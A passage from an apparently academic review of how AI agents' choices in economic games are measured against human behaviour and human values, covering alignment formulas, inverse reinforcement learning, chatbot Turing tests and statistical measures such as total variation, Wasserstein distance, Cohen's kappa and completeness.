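Algn(*n*, *v*) = (sum of Prf(*s*, *s*′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

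Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, apply this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 9 and the lone cooperator nothing. The state is what each player has earned so far, *x* and *y*. For the value of equality, the preference after each round is

1 − 2|*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*),

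which equals 1 when the players have the same amount and −1 when one of them has everything. For personal gain, earning 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round scores −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1.

With no norm, all four outcomes of a single round are possible. Two leave the players equal and two leave one player with everything, so the equality scores average 0. The scores for personal gain also average 0. A ban on defecting leaves only mutual cooperation, which raises the scores to 1 for equality and 1/3 for gain. A ban on cooperating also scores 1 for equality, because both players end up equally poor, but −1/3 for gain. The formula measures how well a norm serves a given value, but someone still has to decide whether equality is the value that matters.

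It also doesn't refer to how people play. In Sally's 1995 meta-analysis, people cooperated 47.4% of the time on average. Two players who each cooperated at that rate would score within 0.02 of zero on both values in a single round of this game, about the same as two players who chose by tossing coins.

Montes and Sierra leave bans and taxes to later work and use the formula to compare strategies, simulating 10,000 games of ten rounds each. They look for an alignment equilibrium, in which neither player can better serve their own value by changing only their own strategy. In one case, one player values gain and the other values equality. If each cooperates at random with some fixed probability, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect, the first for gain and the second to keep the two players' earnings equal. But if the player who values equality can use tit-for-tat, which repeats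 the other player's last move, the player who values gain does best by always cooperating, and both end up better off. The same value can therefore lead to constant defection or almost constant cooperation, depending on the strategies available. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), Montes and Sierra instead start with a chosen value and automatically generate norms to suit it.

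### Standards, evidence, errors and disagreement

Behavioural alignment is judged against recorded human choices, while value alignment requires an aim that someone can justify. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how many researchers compare value alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose objectives may differ. In value alignment the agent works for a principal, whereas in behavioural alignment it owes nothing to the reference population, whose members only supply data. The man with the betting habit could fill both roles, since an agent could use his bank statements to predict what he'll spend or to help him spend less.

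Behavioural alignment and value alignment therefore need different evidence. Researchers can test whether an agent matches people by having both play the same game many times and comparing the results. They may disagree about how close the match needs to be, but they agree about what they are measuring. Value alignment also depends on facts, such as whether the agent paid the rent. But two people who know all the facts can disagree about whether it should have blocked the betting payments, because one cares more about the man's freedom and the other about his welfare. Gabriel calls the choice of values a normative question and building them into a system a technical one. More data on human choices doesn't settle the normative question, because the people who made those choices may have been wrong.

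In behavioural alignment, any departure from what people do is an error, even when it is an improvement. For example, most of GPT-4's simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, which was correct but unlike the public's answers. Agents can also follow their instructions and still fail to match people. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, agents told to be greedy opened with a greedy offer in 896 of 899 ultimatum games. On average, though, they settled for 60–64% of the money, when the human norm for a greedy proposer was at least 70%.

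Behavioural alignment also reproduces human disagreement, while value alignment needs a fair way to deal with it. In the six-country dictator game, 51% of people gave exactly half and 9% gave nothing. An agent that matches them over many runs should also give nothing about 9% of the time. If the same agent handed out a charity's money to people with equal claims, it would leave about one in eleven of them with nothing for no reason. Taking the average doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the average gift was 4.3 units, which many of these people would presumably consider unfair. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people need to agree collectively on principles for AI, because otherwise some will impose their views on others. Gabriel likewise looks for a fair way to choose principles and doesn't expect everyone to accept a single moral theory.

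### Four agents in one game

The prisoner's dilemma that Montes and Sierra use shows that neither kind of alignment implies the other. If we read their payoffs as dollars, cooperating costs a player $3 and gives the other player $6, whatever the other player does. Suppose a mutual-aid fund has an agent play many partners, and wants it to maximise each pair's total earnings and treat all partners alike. The agent's best policy is always to cooperate.

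| | Serves the fund's aim | Fails the fund's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses as people do | Cooperates with everyone, as people in the reference population do | Cooperates with 90% of locals and 30% of outsiders, as people in the reference population do |
| Chooses differently | Always cooperates, while people do so half the time | Always defects, while people cooperate half the time |

The two agents in the top row are equally good copies. They differ only because the people they copy differ, so we can't tell which one serves the fund by measuring likeness. Cooperation rates among the real groups in Sally's collection ranged from 5% to 96.9%, so a perfect copy could do what the fund wants almost always or hardly ever, depending on the group it copied.

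The percentages for locals and outsiders are invented, but they show how an average can hide discrimination. If half the partners are outsiders, people in this population cooperate 60% of the time. An agent that cooperated with 60% of locals and 60% of outsiders would match that overall rate and treat everyone alike, but it would copy these people less accurately than the agent that discriminates. GPT-4's gender bias in the trust game can't be placed in either row of the table without human figures to compare it with.

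Like the agent that always cooperates, three of the mid-2024 chatbots described earlier cooperated every time, compared with 45% of people. That would suit the fund, but suppose a client has hired the agent to earn as much as it can for her. Each act of cooperation now costs her 3 dollars, so the agent that always cooperates fails her and the one that always defects serves her. Neither agent has changed how it plays, so their behavioural alignment is also unchanged if the reference population stays the same.

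### Revealed preference as a bridge

Economists often treat people's choices as revealing their preferences. If they are right, an agent that learns from people's choices also learns what they want, and the two kinds of alignment seem to coincide. Gabriel sees practical advantages in this approach, since the data are available and an agent sensitive to other people's preferences is less likely to do things that nobody wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers already rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although people may click on things that do them no good.

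A choice usually fits several motives. Suppose a player cooperates in the game above, and she values each dollar the other player receives at *w* times one of her own. Cooperating costs her 3 dollars and gives the other player 6, so it is worthwhile when 6*w* > 3, or when *w* is above 1/2. An observer who sees her cooperate can't tell whether *w* is 0.6 or 5. Offering her the chance to pay 3 dollars to give the other player 4 would separate these two cases, because that is worthwhile only when *w* is above 3/4. Both inferences assume that she cares about the other player's earnings, but she might instead be following a rule about keeping faith, or have misread the payoffs. In Montes and Sierra's game, an observer who saw both players defect every time couldn't tell which of them valued equality.

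Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this kind of inference systematic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. IRL starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In a common version, the programmer lists features of a situation *s*, written *f*₁(*s*), *f*₂(*s*) and so on, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

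*R*(*s*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*) + …

The program starts with an estimate of the weights, computes how someone with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights until the computed behaviour is close to the recorded behaviour.

Many sets of weights will usually fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy. In the extreme case, if all the weights are zero, every behaviour is optimal. To choose between them, the program needs assumptions about how rational people are. If it assumes that the man with the betting habit is pursuing his aims efficiently, it will conclude that he values betting highly, when he may be addicted and wish he could stop. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that rational choice theory replaces the question of what people care about with the question of how they should maximise utility.

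Inferring aims still has a clear advantage over copying acts. A program that only copies a driver's route to work has no basis for choosing another when a road closes, but one that has worked out where she is going can find another way. An agent can also use an inferred aim to help the person who has it. If it works out that a man is looking for his keys, it can help him search, whereas an agent that only copied him would repeat his movements. Gabriel describes agents that observe people, work out what they are trying to achieve and cooperate with them.

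Better inference doesn't remove Gabriel's moral objections. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how other people should live, and some of these are malicious. They also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has always been poor may ask for little because they expect little. An agent could infer all these preferences correctly and still do harm by satisfying them. Inferred aims help explain why people choose as they do, which makes them useful for behavioural alignment. But knowing people's aims doesn't determine which ones an agent should serve, so someone still has to decide that.

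In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, the developers write the utility function themselves instead of inferring it from human choices, so it is at least clear who chose the aim.

### Learning altruism from two groups of players

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could use IRL to learn a group's altruism by observing how its members play. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, make onion soup against the clock and are scored separately. One cook has onions close to the stove, while the other has to walk much further for them. The better-placed cook can pass onions across a counter, but this takes time away from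 making soup.

In the first round, participants were in the better position, and a computer-controlled partner called for help. Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The difference was less than half the typical spread within each group, so many White participants were more generous than many Latino ones. It was statistically significant only in the first round.

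Oliveira and colleagues then used IRL to learn a reward function from each group. Both functions gave a high value to having onions in the pot. The one learned from Latino participants gave more value to an onion on the shared counter and to the other cook holding an onion. The researchers tested both functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the Latino-trained agent tended to share more in all six.

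In a harder test, the agents faced a different task. Each received a regular salary and decided at every step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. This transfer was partly the researchers' own work, because they specified by hand that an onion in one task corresponded to money in the other. They didn't run the donation task with people, so we don't know whether Latino and White participants would differ in the same way.

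Oliveira and colleagues describe what the agents learned as cultural values, but they judge the agents by behavioural alignment. They write that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people's donations didn't match the agents' predictions. They didn't measure participants' beliefs or intentions, or ask whether passing 0.24 onions per soup is better than passing 0.14. They recognise that the same method could learn prejudice from a group where prejudice is common, and suggest filters to stop an agent from learning or doing anything discriminatory, illegal or contrary to a society's principles. Those filters would have to come from a source other than the recorded play.

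People's altruism also changed during the experiment. In the second round, participants moved to the worse position, and half of them had a partner who passed them onions. Those who received help were more generous in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A reward function with fixed weights would not capture this change unless one of its features recorded how others had treated the player. Without such a feature, an agent could match a group's average in one round but fail to match how the group's behaviour changes between rounds.

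### What models say they value and what they do

Since choices are an uncertain guide to values, researchers sometimes ask a model directly what it values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice matches their answers, using 4,941 scenarios in which someone wants guidance on a dilemma. For each scenario, a model first said whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and achievement. It then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Other language models judged which values the advice promoted.

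Rakshit and colleagues scored the match between stated values and advice on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels get about 0.30. In a sample of 500 scenarios, the four models they tested scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they answered immediately. When the models reasoned first, the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B fell by about 0.04, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 0.02. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. When another system corrected the finished advice, the advice matched the stated values more closely than when it corrected the reasoning.

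The gap is probably smaller than these scores suggest. The judging models' ratings matched those of human annotators only moderately well, and advice counted as a mismatch even if it simply didn't address a value the model had endorsed. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and two of the other models are small, so the finding that reasoning widens the gap may not apply to the strongest current models. The "actions" in this study are pieces of advice, which have no consequences for the model.

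Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, report more consistency. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power, and then gave them psychological questionnaires about charity, helping, personality and everyday behaviour. The relationships among values in the models' answers were similar to those in humans, with similarity scores averaging about 0.8 out of 1. The links between values and behaviour correlated with those in human studies at 0.59 on average. Simulations of a whole population improved when they used real data on how many people hold each value above all others, and improved further when a model with no assigned value stood in for the 53% of people who have no dominant one.

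These results are compatible with Rakshit and colleagues' because the models had different tasks. On a questionnaire, a model has to say what a person with certain values would do, and the models seem to do this fairly well. Mannekote and colleagues' trust games, in which personas often failed to play as the model had predicted, suggest that this ability doesn't always carry over into choices. Yehudai and colleagues measured likeness to people, so a model that convincingly answers as someone who craves power does well on their test, whether or not anyone should want an agent with that value.

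An agent that states the right values but doesn't act on them fails at value alignment. But people often fail to act on values they profess, so a behaviourally aligned agent would do the same, about as often and over the same values. Without human answers to the same scenarios, we can't tell from a score of 0.45 whether a model is more or less consistent than people.

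## Measures of how closely an agent's choices match human choices

The trust study called GPT-4's behavioural alignment "high" but did not quantify it. Behavioural alignment can be measured in several ways, and an agent can match people closely on one measure and very poorly on another. Some measures compare only average choices, while others compare whole distributions of choices, responses to a change in the rules, or the choices of particular people.

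### Averages and distributions

Suppose that in a dictator game with $10, 60% of people give $5 and 40% give nothing. Agent A always gives $3, agent B always gives $5, and agent C gives $5 in 60% of its runs and nothing in the rest.

The simplest measure is the mean gap, which is the difference between the agent's average choice and people's, ignoring the sign:

mean gap = |agent's average − people's average|

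People give 3 dollars on average, so the gap is 0 for agents A and C and 2 dollars for agent B. Agent A gets a perfect score although nobody in the population does what it does.

To check for a distributional match, we have to compare how often each choice occurs. Let *a*(*x*) be the share of the agent's runs in which it chooses *x*, and *h*(*x*) the share of people who choose *x*. The total variation distance is

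TV = ½ × (sum of |*a*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)| over every possible choice *x*).

This measure runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no choice in common. It equals the smallest share of the agent's choices that would have to change to match the human distribution. Agent B would have to change 40% of its gifts from 5 dollars to nothing, so it scores 0.4. Agent A would have to change all of its gifts, so it scores 1.

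Total variation ignores how far apart two choices are. An agent that always gave 4.90 dollars would score 1, the same as agent A, although it does almost exactly what most people do. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the average distance by which the agent's choices must move to turn its distribution into the human one, by the shortest route. When choices are in whole dollars,

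*W* = sum of |*A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)| over every *x*,

where *A*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) are the shares of the agent's choices and of people's choices that are *x* or less. For agent A, 60% of the gifts must rise by 2 dollars and 40% must fall by 3, so *W* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 dollars. For agent B, 40% of the gifts must fall by 5 dollars, which makes 2.

| | Mean gap | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
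|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always 3) | $0 | 1 | $2.40 |
| Agent B (always 5) | $2 | 0.4 | $2 |
| Agent C (5 or nothing) | $0 | 0 | $0 |

In practice, even agent C would rarely score exactly 0, because its choices over a limited number of runs vary by chance. In 50 runs it would give 5 dollars about 30 times, but often 27 or 33, and its total variation would average between 0.05 and 0.06. To interpret a small distance, we need to compare it with the distance that chance alone would produce, or with the distance between two groups of people.

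### A Turing test for choices

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with human interrogators in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and three current AI systems passed at least half the time when suitably prompted. In *A Turing Test* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues replaced the conversation with economic games and the interrogator with a calculation.

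The test draws one action at random from the chatbot's runs and one from the human data, then checks which of the two is more common among people. If the chatbot's action is more common, the chatbot wins. If both are equally common, usually because they are the same action, it's a tie. In symbols, the chance of a win is

P(win) = sum of *a*(*x*) × *h*(*y*) over all pairs in which *h*(*x*) > *h*(*y*).

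Agent A always loses, since nobody gives 3 dollars. Agent B wins when the person gives nothing, which happens 40% of the time, and ties the other 60%. Agent C wins when it gives 5 and the person gives nothing (0.6 × 0.4, or 24%), loses in the opposite case (also 24%) and ties otherwise. Agent C matches the population perfectly but only breaks even, as one randomly drawn person would against another. Agent B does better because it always makes the most common choice, so an agent can score better on this test by varying less than people do.

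Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that always made the most common human choice would never lose. They considered an interrogator who also knows how the AI plays, but rejected the idea as less faithful to Turing. Such an interrogator would identify agent B whenever the person gave nothing, because agent B never does, and would have to guess when both gave 5. In a related point about conversational tests, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of a Turing test, a machine should never outperform people, so its best possible score is 50%.

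#### Games and data

The human data came from MobLab, a platform for running economic games in classrooms. They cover 88,595 people in 59 countries, mostly college and high-school students, who played between 2015 and 2023. Mei and colleagues had two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, play each role, usually in 30 separate sessions. The models got the same instructions as the students but were not paid.

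Four of the games were the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, each with 100 dollars at stake, and a five-round prisoner's dilemma, from which the test uses the first move. The fifth was a public goods game. Each of four players has 20 dollars and decides how much to put into a common fund, and every player receives half of the fund's total. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor but two dollars to the group as a whole. In the sixth, the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a fixed amount for each, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Opening *k* boxes therefore pays *k*(100 − *k*)/100 times that amount on average, which is highest at 50 boxes.

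#### Results

The table gives GPT-4's results over 10,000 random draws per role. The last column shows how often one person beat another, which is the benchmark for an ordinary human player.

| Role | GPT-4 won | Tied | GPT-4 lost | Person beat person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum, responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
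| Trust, trustor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
| Trust, trustee | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 beat the human benchmark in five of the eight roles and on average, so Mei and colleagues conclude that it passes. GPT-3.5 fell short of the benchmark in six roles and on average, so it fails.

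GPT-4's record as a dictator shows that an agent can pass while scoring poorly on the mean gap and total variation. It gave exactly 50 dollars in every run, while people gave an average of 25.68 dollars, so the mean gap is about 24 dollars. The ties suggest that only about a fifth of people gave the same amount as GPT-4, which makes the total variation about 0.8. GPT-4 still won more often than it lost, because 50 dollars is a popular gift and many other people's gifts were scattered over less popular amounts.

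The prisoner's dilemma shows the same bias. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its first moves, while 45.1% of people did, and it lost heavily on this measure. An agent that always defected would never have lost, because people defected slightly more often than they cooperated. It would have scored better than an agent that cooperated exactly as often as people do.

Mei and colleagues don't count GPT-4's narrow range of choices against it. They point out that the human data contain mostly one choice per person, while all the runs come from one chatbot, and that a single person asked repeatedly might vary just as little. This defence is fair if the agent only has to pass for one person, but it doesn't help an economist who wants 1,000 runs to stand for 1,000 people. Someone who saw 30 of GPT-4's gifts next to the gifts of 30 people could easily tell them apart, even though the study's abstract describes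 GPT-4 as statistically indistinguishable from a random human.

Mei and colleagues also gave the chatbots a standard personality questionnaire and compared their answers with 19,719 human responses. GPT-4 scored as less agreeable than about two-thirds of people, although it was more generous than most in the games. An agent's answers about itself can evidently resemble people's more or less closely than its choices do.

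#### Weights on the two players' payoffs

Mei and colleagues also estimated what the players seemed to be maximising. They assumed that a player's utility is

*U* = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

A player with *b* = 1 is selfish, one with *b* = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with *b* = ½ wants the largest total. For each value of *b*, the researchers calculated the highest average utility a player could get against the human partners in the data. They measured how far each choice fell short, as a proportion of that maximum, and averaged the squares of these shortfalls. The best estimate of *b* is the value that gives the smallest average.

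Over all the games, this gave 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. The difference is less informative than it looks, because the error for people was almost the same at *b* = 0.5 (0.05) as at *b* = 0.6 (0.04). The formula also can't explain dictators' gifts when *b* is 0.5. The two payoffs always add up to 100 dollars, so every gift, including nothing, is equally good.

A second version uses square roots, so that each extra dollar counts for less the more a player already has:

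*U* = (*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)².

With *b* = ½, an equal split is now worth 50 and keeping everything is worth 25. Mei and colleagues used a method that allows for some randomness in choices, and estimated dictators' weights at 0.66 for people, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4. A dictator with a weight of 0.66 would do best to keep about $79, which is close to what people kept on average.

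In the ultimatum game, selfishness (*b* = 1) fitted everyone's choices best. Offering half is profitable there because people often refuse smaller offers. GPT-4 earned an average of 45.98 dollars as a proposer, compared with 33.51 for people. The same 50-dollar offer therefore looks generous in one game and selfish in another, and a weight averaged over both games describes neither very well.

### Five more chatbots

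Xie and colleagues repeated the test in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* with the leading models of five companies in mid-2024. They added the Wasserstein distance because the Turing test can't show whether a chatbot reproduces the full range of human choices. The comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Chatbot | Won | Tied | Lost | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
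| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 29.5% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 22.2% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 20.2% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 17.2% | 52.9% | 22.2 |

Xie and colleagues say all five models show a remarkable ability to pass, although Claude and Gemini did worse than an ordinary human player, who beats another person 39.5% of the time. Gemini lost 82.5% of its comparisons as proposer in the ultimatum game, where it often offered its partner 90 dollars or more. GPT-4o lost 75.9% of its comparisons in the bomb risk game, where it was unusually cautious and opened 14 boxes on average.

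Ranking the models by distance gives a different order from the Turing test. Claude came second from last in the test but is the second closest to people, while GPT-4o is the furthest from people even though it did slightly better in the test than the average person. Llama won most often, partly because it was predictable. In the bomb risk game, for example, it never lost, because it kept to the popular choice of 50 boxes.

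The distances are hard to interpret on their own because Xie and colleagues combine games played in dollars, boxes and yes-or-no choices into a single figure without explaining how. But we can compare the distances with one another. Llama and Mistral are only 4.5 apart, much closer to each other than either is to people. Of the 17 models in the full comparison, an older version of GPT-3.5 came closest to people, at 17.2. Xie and colleagues think this is because its choices were more varied.

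### The 11–20 money request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compares whole distributions of answers in a game that Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20.

Asking for 20 is the safe choice. A player who expects the other to do this should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each step down requires one more level of reasoning about the other player. The most common answer among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17, which corresponds to three levels of reasoning.

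Gao and colleagues had eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, play the game in 1,000 separate sessions each. The more advanced models mostly answered 19 or 20, which implies one level of reasoning or none, and GPT-4 answered 19 every time.

They measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If *m*(*x*) is halfway between *a*(*x*) and *h*(*x*), then

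JS = ½ × sum of *a*(*x*) ln(*a*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) + ½ × sum of *h*(*x*) ln(*h*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4, which always answered 19, scored 0.50. That score implies that about 12% of people also answered 19, so GPT-4's total variation distance was about 0.88, even though its answer was only 2 shekels from the most common human answer.

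More varied answers didn't guarantee a better match. GPT-3.5's answers were more spread out than people's, yet its divergence from them was 0.42. Size didn't help much either, since the closest of the eight models, Llama 3 8B at 0.39, was one of the smallest. To test whether chance could explain the differences, Gao and colleagues pooled the human and model answers and shuffled the labels 10,000 times. For all eight models, the shuffled data almost never produced a divergence as large as the real one.

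#### Attempts to close the gap

Gao and colleagues then tried most of the usual ways to make a model behave differently:

- They told the model to think step by step, to take a deep breath or to treat the task as important to the user's career. GPT-4 continued to answer 19.
- They told it to play as a human or as a rational player, and translated the rules into Chinese, Spanish and German. GPT-4 nearly always answered 20 in Chinese, and GPT-3.5 in Spanish had one of the worst scores of all, at 0.62.
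- They gave the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 Americans who had played the game. The models' answers became no more varied.
- They included three sample answers with reasons in the prompt. The models largely copied the samples.
- They let GPT-4 consult the article that reported the original experiment. This reduced its divergence to 0.13, which was still significantly different from people.

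Gao and colleagues conclude that the first group of prompts rarely helped, and that the changes in the smaller models did not make them behave more like people. In their figures, however, the deep-breath prompt reduced Llama 3 8B's divergence from 0.39 to 0.19, although the model's answers were still easy to distinguish from people's.

Only extra training on a reconstruction of the 108 human answers and the reasons for them produced a match. GPT-4o trained this way scored 0.015, and the shuffling test no longer detected a difference between its answers and people's. GPT-3.5 with the same training came close, at 0.03, but failed the test. Both models were in effect trained on the answers, so the result doesn't show how they would play any other game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on extensive data from human experiments, is a fairer test of whether such training carries over to a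 new game. It gave varied answers but scored 0.20.

Some models seem to have misunderstood the rules. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes explained that it would earn the bonus by asking for one shekel more than the other player, and GPT-3.5 said that asking for 12 shekels would lead to the largest possible payout. Gao and colleagues also asked the models to recite the instructions for two games. The models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest, a much better-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning, but almost never for the 11–20 game. The researchers suspect that some of the reported similarity to human choices in classic games comes from recall. This is plausible, though the models' confusion over the rules could explain some of the difference between the two games.

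### Responses to a changed condition

All the measures so far take one situation at a time. To see whether an agent responds as people do when the situation changes, we can compare the size of the two responses:

ratio of treatment effects = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the agent's average choices before and after the change, and *h*₀ and *h*₁ are people's. A ratio of 1 means that the agent responds exactly as strongly as people do. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that it responds too weakly, and a negative one that it responds in the wrong direction.

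In the trust study, GPT-4's ratio was about 0.25 when the trustee lost the chance to return money and about 2 when a person replaced a lottery. Their average is a little over 1, which looks like a near-perfect match even though both ratios are far from 1, so such ratios are best reported separately.

GPT-4's results in Mei and colleagues' data are worse. People offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but GPT-4 offered 50 dollars in both, so its ratio is 0, even though it beat the human benchmark in both roles. People acting as trustees tend to return a larger share of the money when the trustor has sent more, but GPT-4 returned a smaller share after the largest transfer. Mei and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the games and the order of the roles affected the chatbots' choices, but they describe this part of the work as far from systematic and suggest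 comparing the effects with those on people.

The ratio is unreliable when people hardly respond, because its denominator is close to zero. Gao and colleagues tested one such case, a "costless" version of the 11–20 game in which every request below 20 pays 17 shekels before any bonus, so players lose no more money by reasoning further down the chain. People's answers didn't change significantly, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed markedly. In this case it is better to report the agent's change directly.

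Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers in the costless version. But they also didn't change them in another version, in which a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, whereas people chose 19 more often. An agent that never changes its answers will match people whenever they don't change theirs, so a fair test needs versions that change people's choices as well as versions that don't.

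With more than two situations, researchers can compare rates of choice across all of them. If the agent cooperates at rate *aᵢ* in game *i* and people cooperate at rate *hᵢ*, the correlation is

*r* = sum of (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*hᵢ* − *h̄*) / √[sum of (*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × sum of (*hᵢ* − *h̄*)²],

where *ā* and *h̄* are the averages over the games. It is close to 1 when the agent cooperates most in the games where people do. Suppose people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three games, and an agent cooperates 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, although the agent cooperates far too much and responds to the differences between games only a quarter as strongly as people. A high correlation shows that an agent gets the order of the situations right, and the mean gap and the ratio are needed to show the rest.

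### Individual choices

An agent can match a population perfectly without matching anybody in it. Suppose we pair each run of agent C with one of the people in the dictator example. Both give 5 dollars in 36% of the pairs and both give nothing in 16%, so they agree 52% of the time. That is no more than we would expect from two unconnected choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of accidental agreement:

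κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each side makes each choice. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Agents B and C both have a kappa of 0, although B agrees with 60% of people. Without information about who gives and who doesn't, an agent can do no better than 60%, which it achieves by predicting the most common choice for everyone. This strategy predicts individual choices best but poorly reproduces the mix of choices in the population.

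Another agent might know something about each person. Of every 100 people, 60 give 5 dollars and 40 give nothing, and the agent makes the same choice as 50 of the givers and 30 of the others, so it agrees with 80 people. It still makes each choice as often as the population does, so chance agreement remains 52% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. This agent matches both the distribution of choices and many individual people's choices.

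If the agent gives probabilities instead of a single guess, we can ask how likely it considered the choices that people actually made. The usual score is the average log-likelihood,

*L* = (1/*n*) × sum of ln *qᵢ*,

where *qᵢ* is the probability that the agent gave to person *i*'s actual choice. It is never above 0, and higher is better. If agent C gives everyone a 60% chance of giving 5 dollars, it scores −0.67. An agent that put that chance at 90% would score −0.98, because it would be badly wrong about the people who gave nothing. Agent B considers a gift of nothing impossible, so the first person who keeps the money makes its score minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this by reserving a small probability for every permitted choice, but the amount they reserve then affects the score.

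### Completeness: how much was there to predict?

People facing the same choice often decide differently, and the same person may decide differently on another day. Some error is unavoidable, so a low score may reflect either a bad agent or an unpredictable choice. In the six-country trust game, for example, 82% of the variation in transfers was left unexplained, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether a better model could have explained more with the same information.

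Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, address this by comparing a model with the best prediction that anyone could make. Completeness is the fraction of the predictable variation that the model captures:

completeness = (*E*(naive) − *E*(model)) / (*E*(naive) − *E*(best)),

where *E* is the average prediction error. The naive prediction ignores the details of the situation, and the best one makes full use of them. Suppose that a naive prediction of what people will send in various trust games has an average squared error of 10, an agent's has 7 and the best possible has 6. The agent has removed only 30% of the error, but its completeness is 3/4, or 75%, because the most anyone could remove is 40%.

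Researchers have to estimate the best possible error. An earlier version of *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) did this with machine learning, which searches for any pattern that helps prediction, whether or not a theory explains it. The paper applied the completeness measure to three problems: how much guaranteed money people value as much as a lottery, what they do the first time they play a game, and what they produce when they try to make up a random sequence. Completeness varied considerably between existing models. For the made-up sequences, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) had found that existing behavioural models captured only about 15% of the predictable variation.

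A high figure means that the model's predictions could improve little with the same information, though people's choices may still be hard to predict. Fudenberg and colleagues contrast the movements of planets, which known features predict well, with those of stock prices, which vary widely whatever we know about them. If researchers learned something new about the participants, such as how they had behaved in other games, the lowest possible error could fall, which would reduce the model's completeness.

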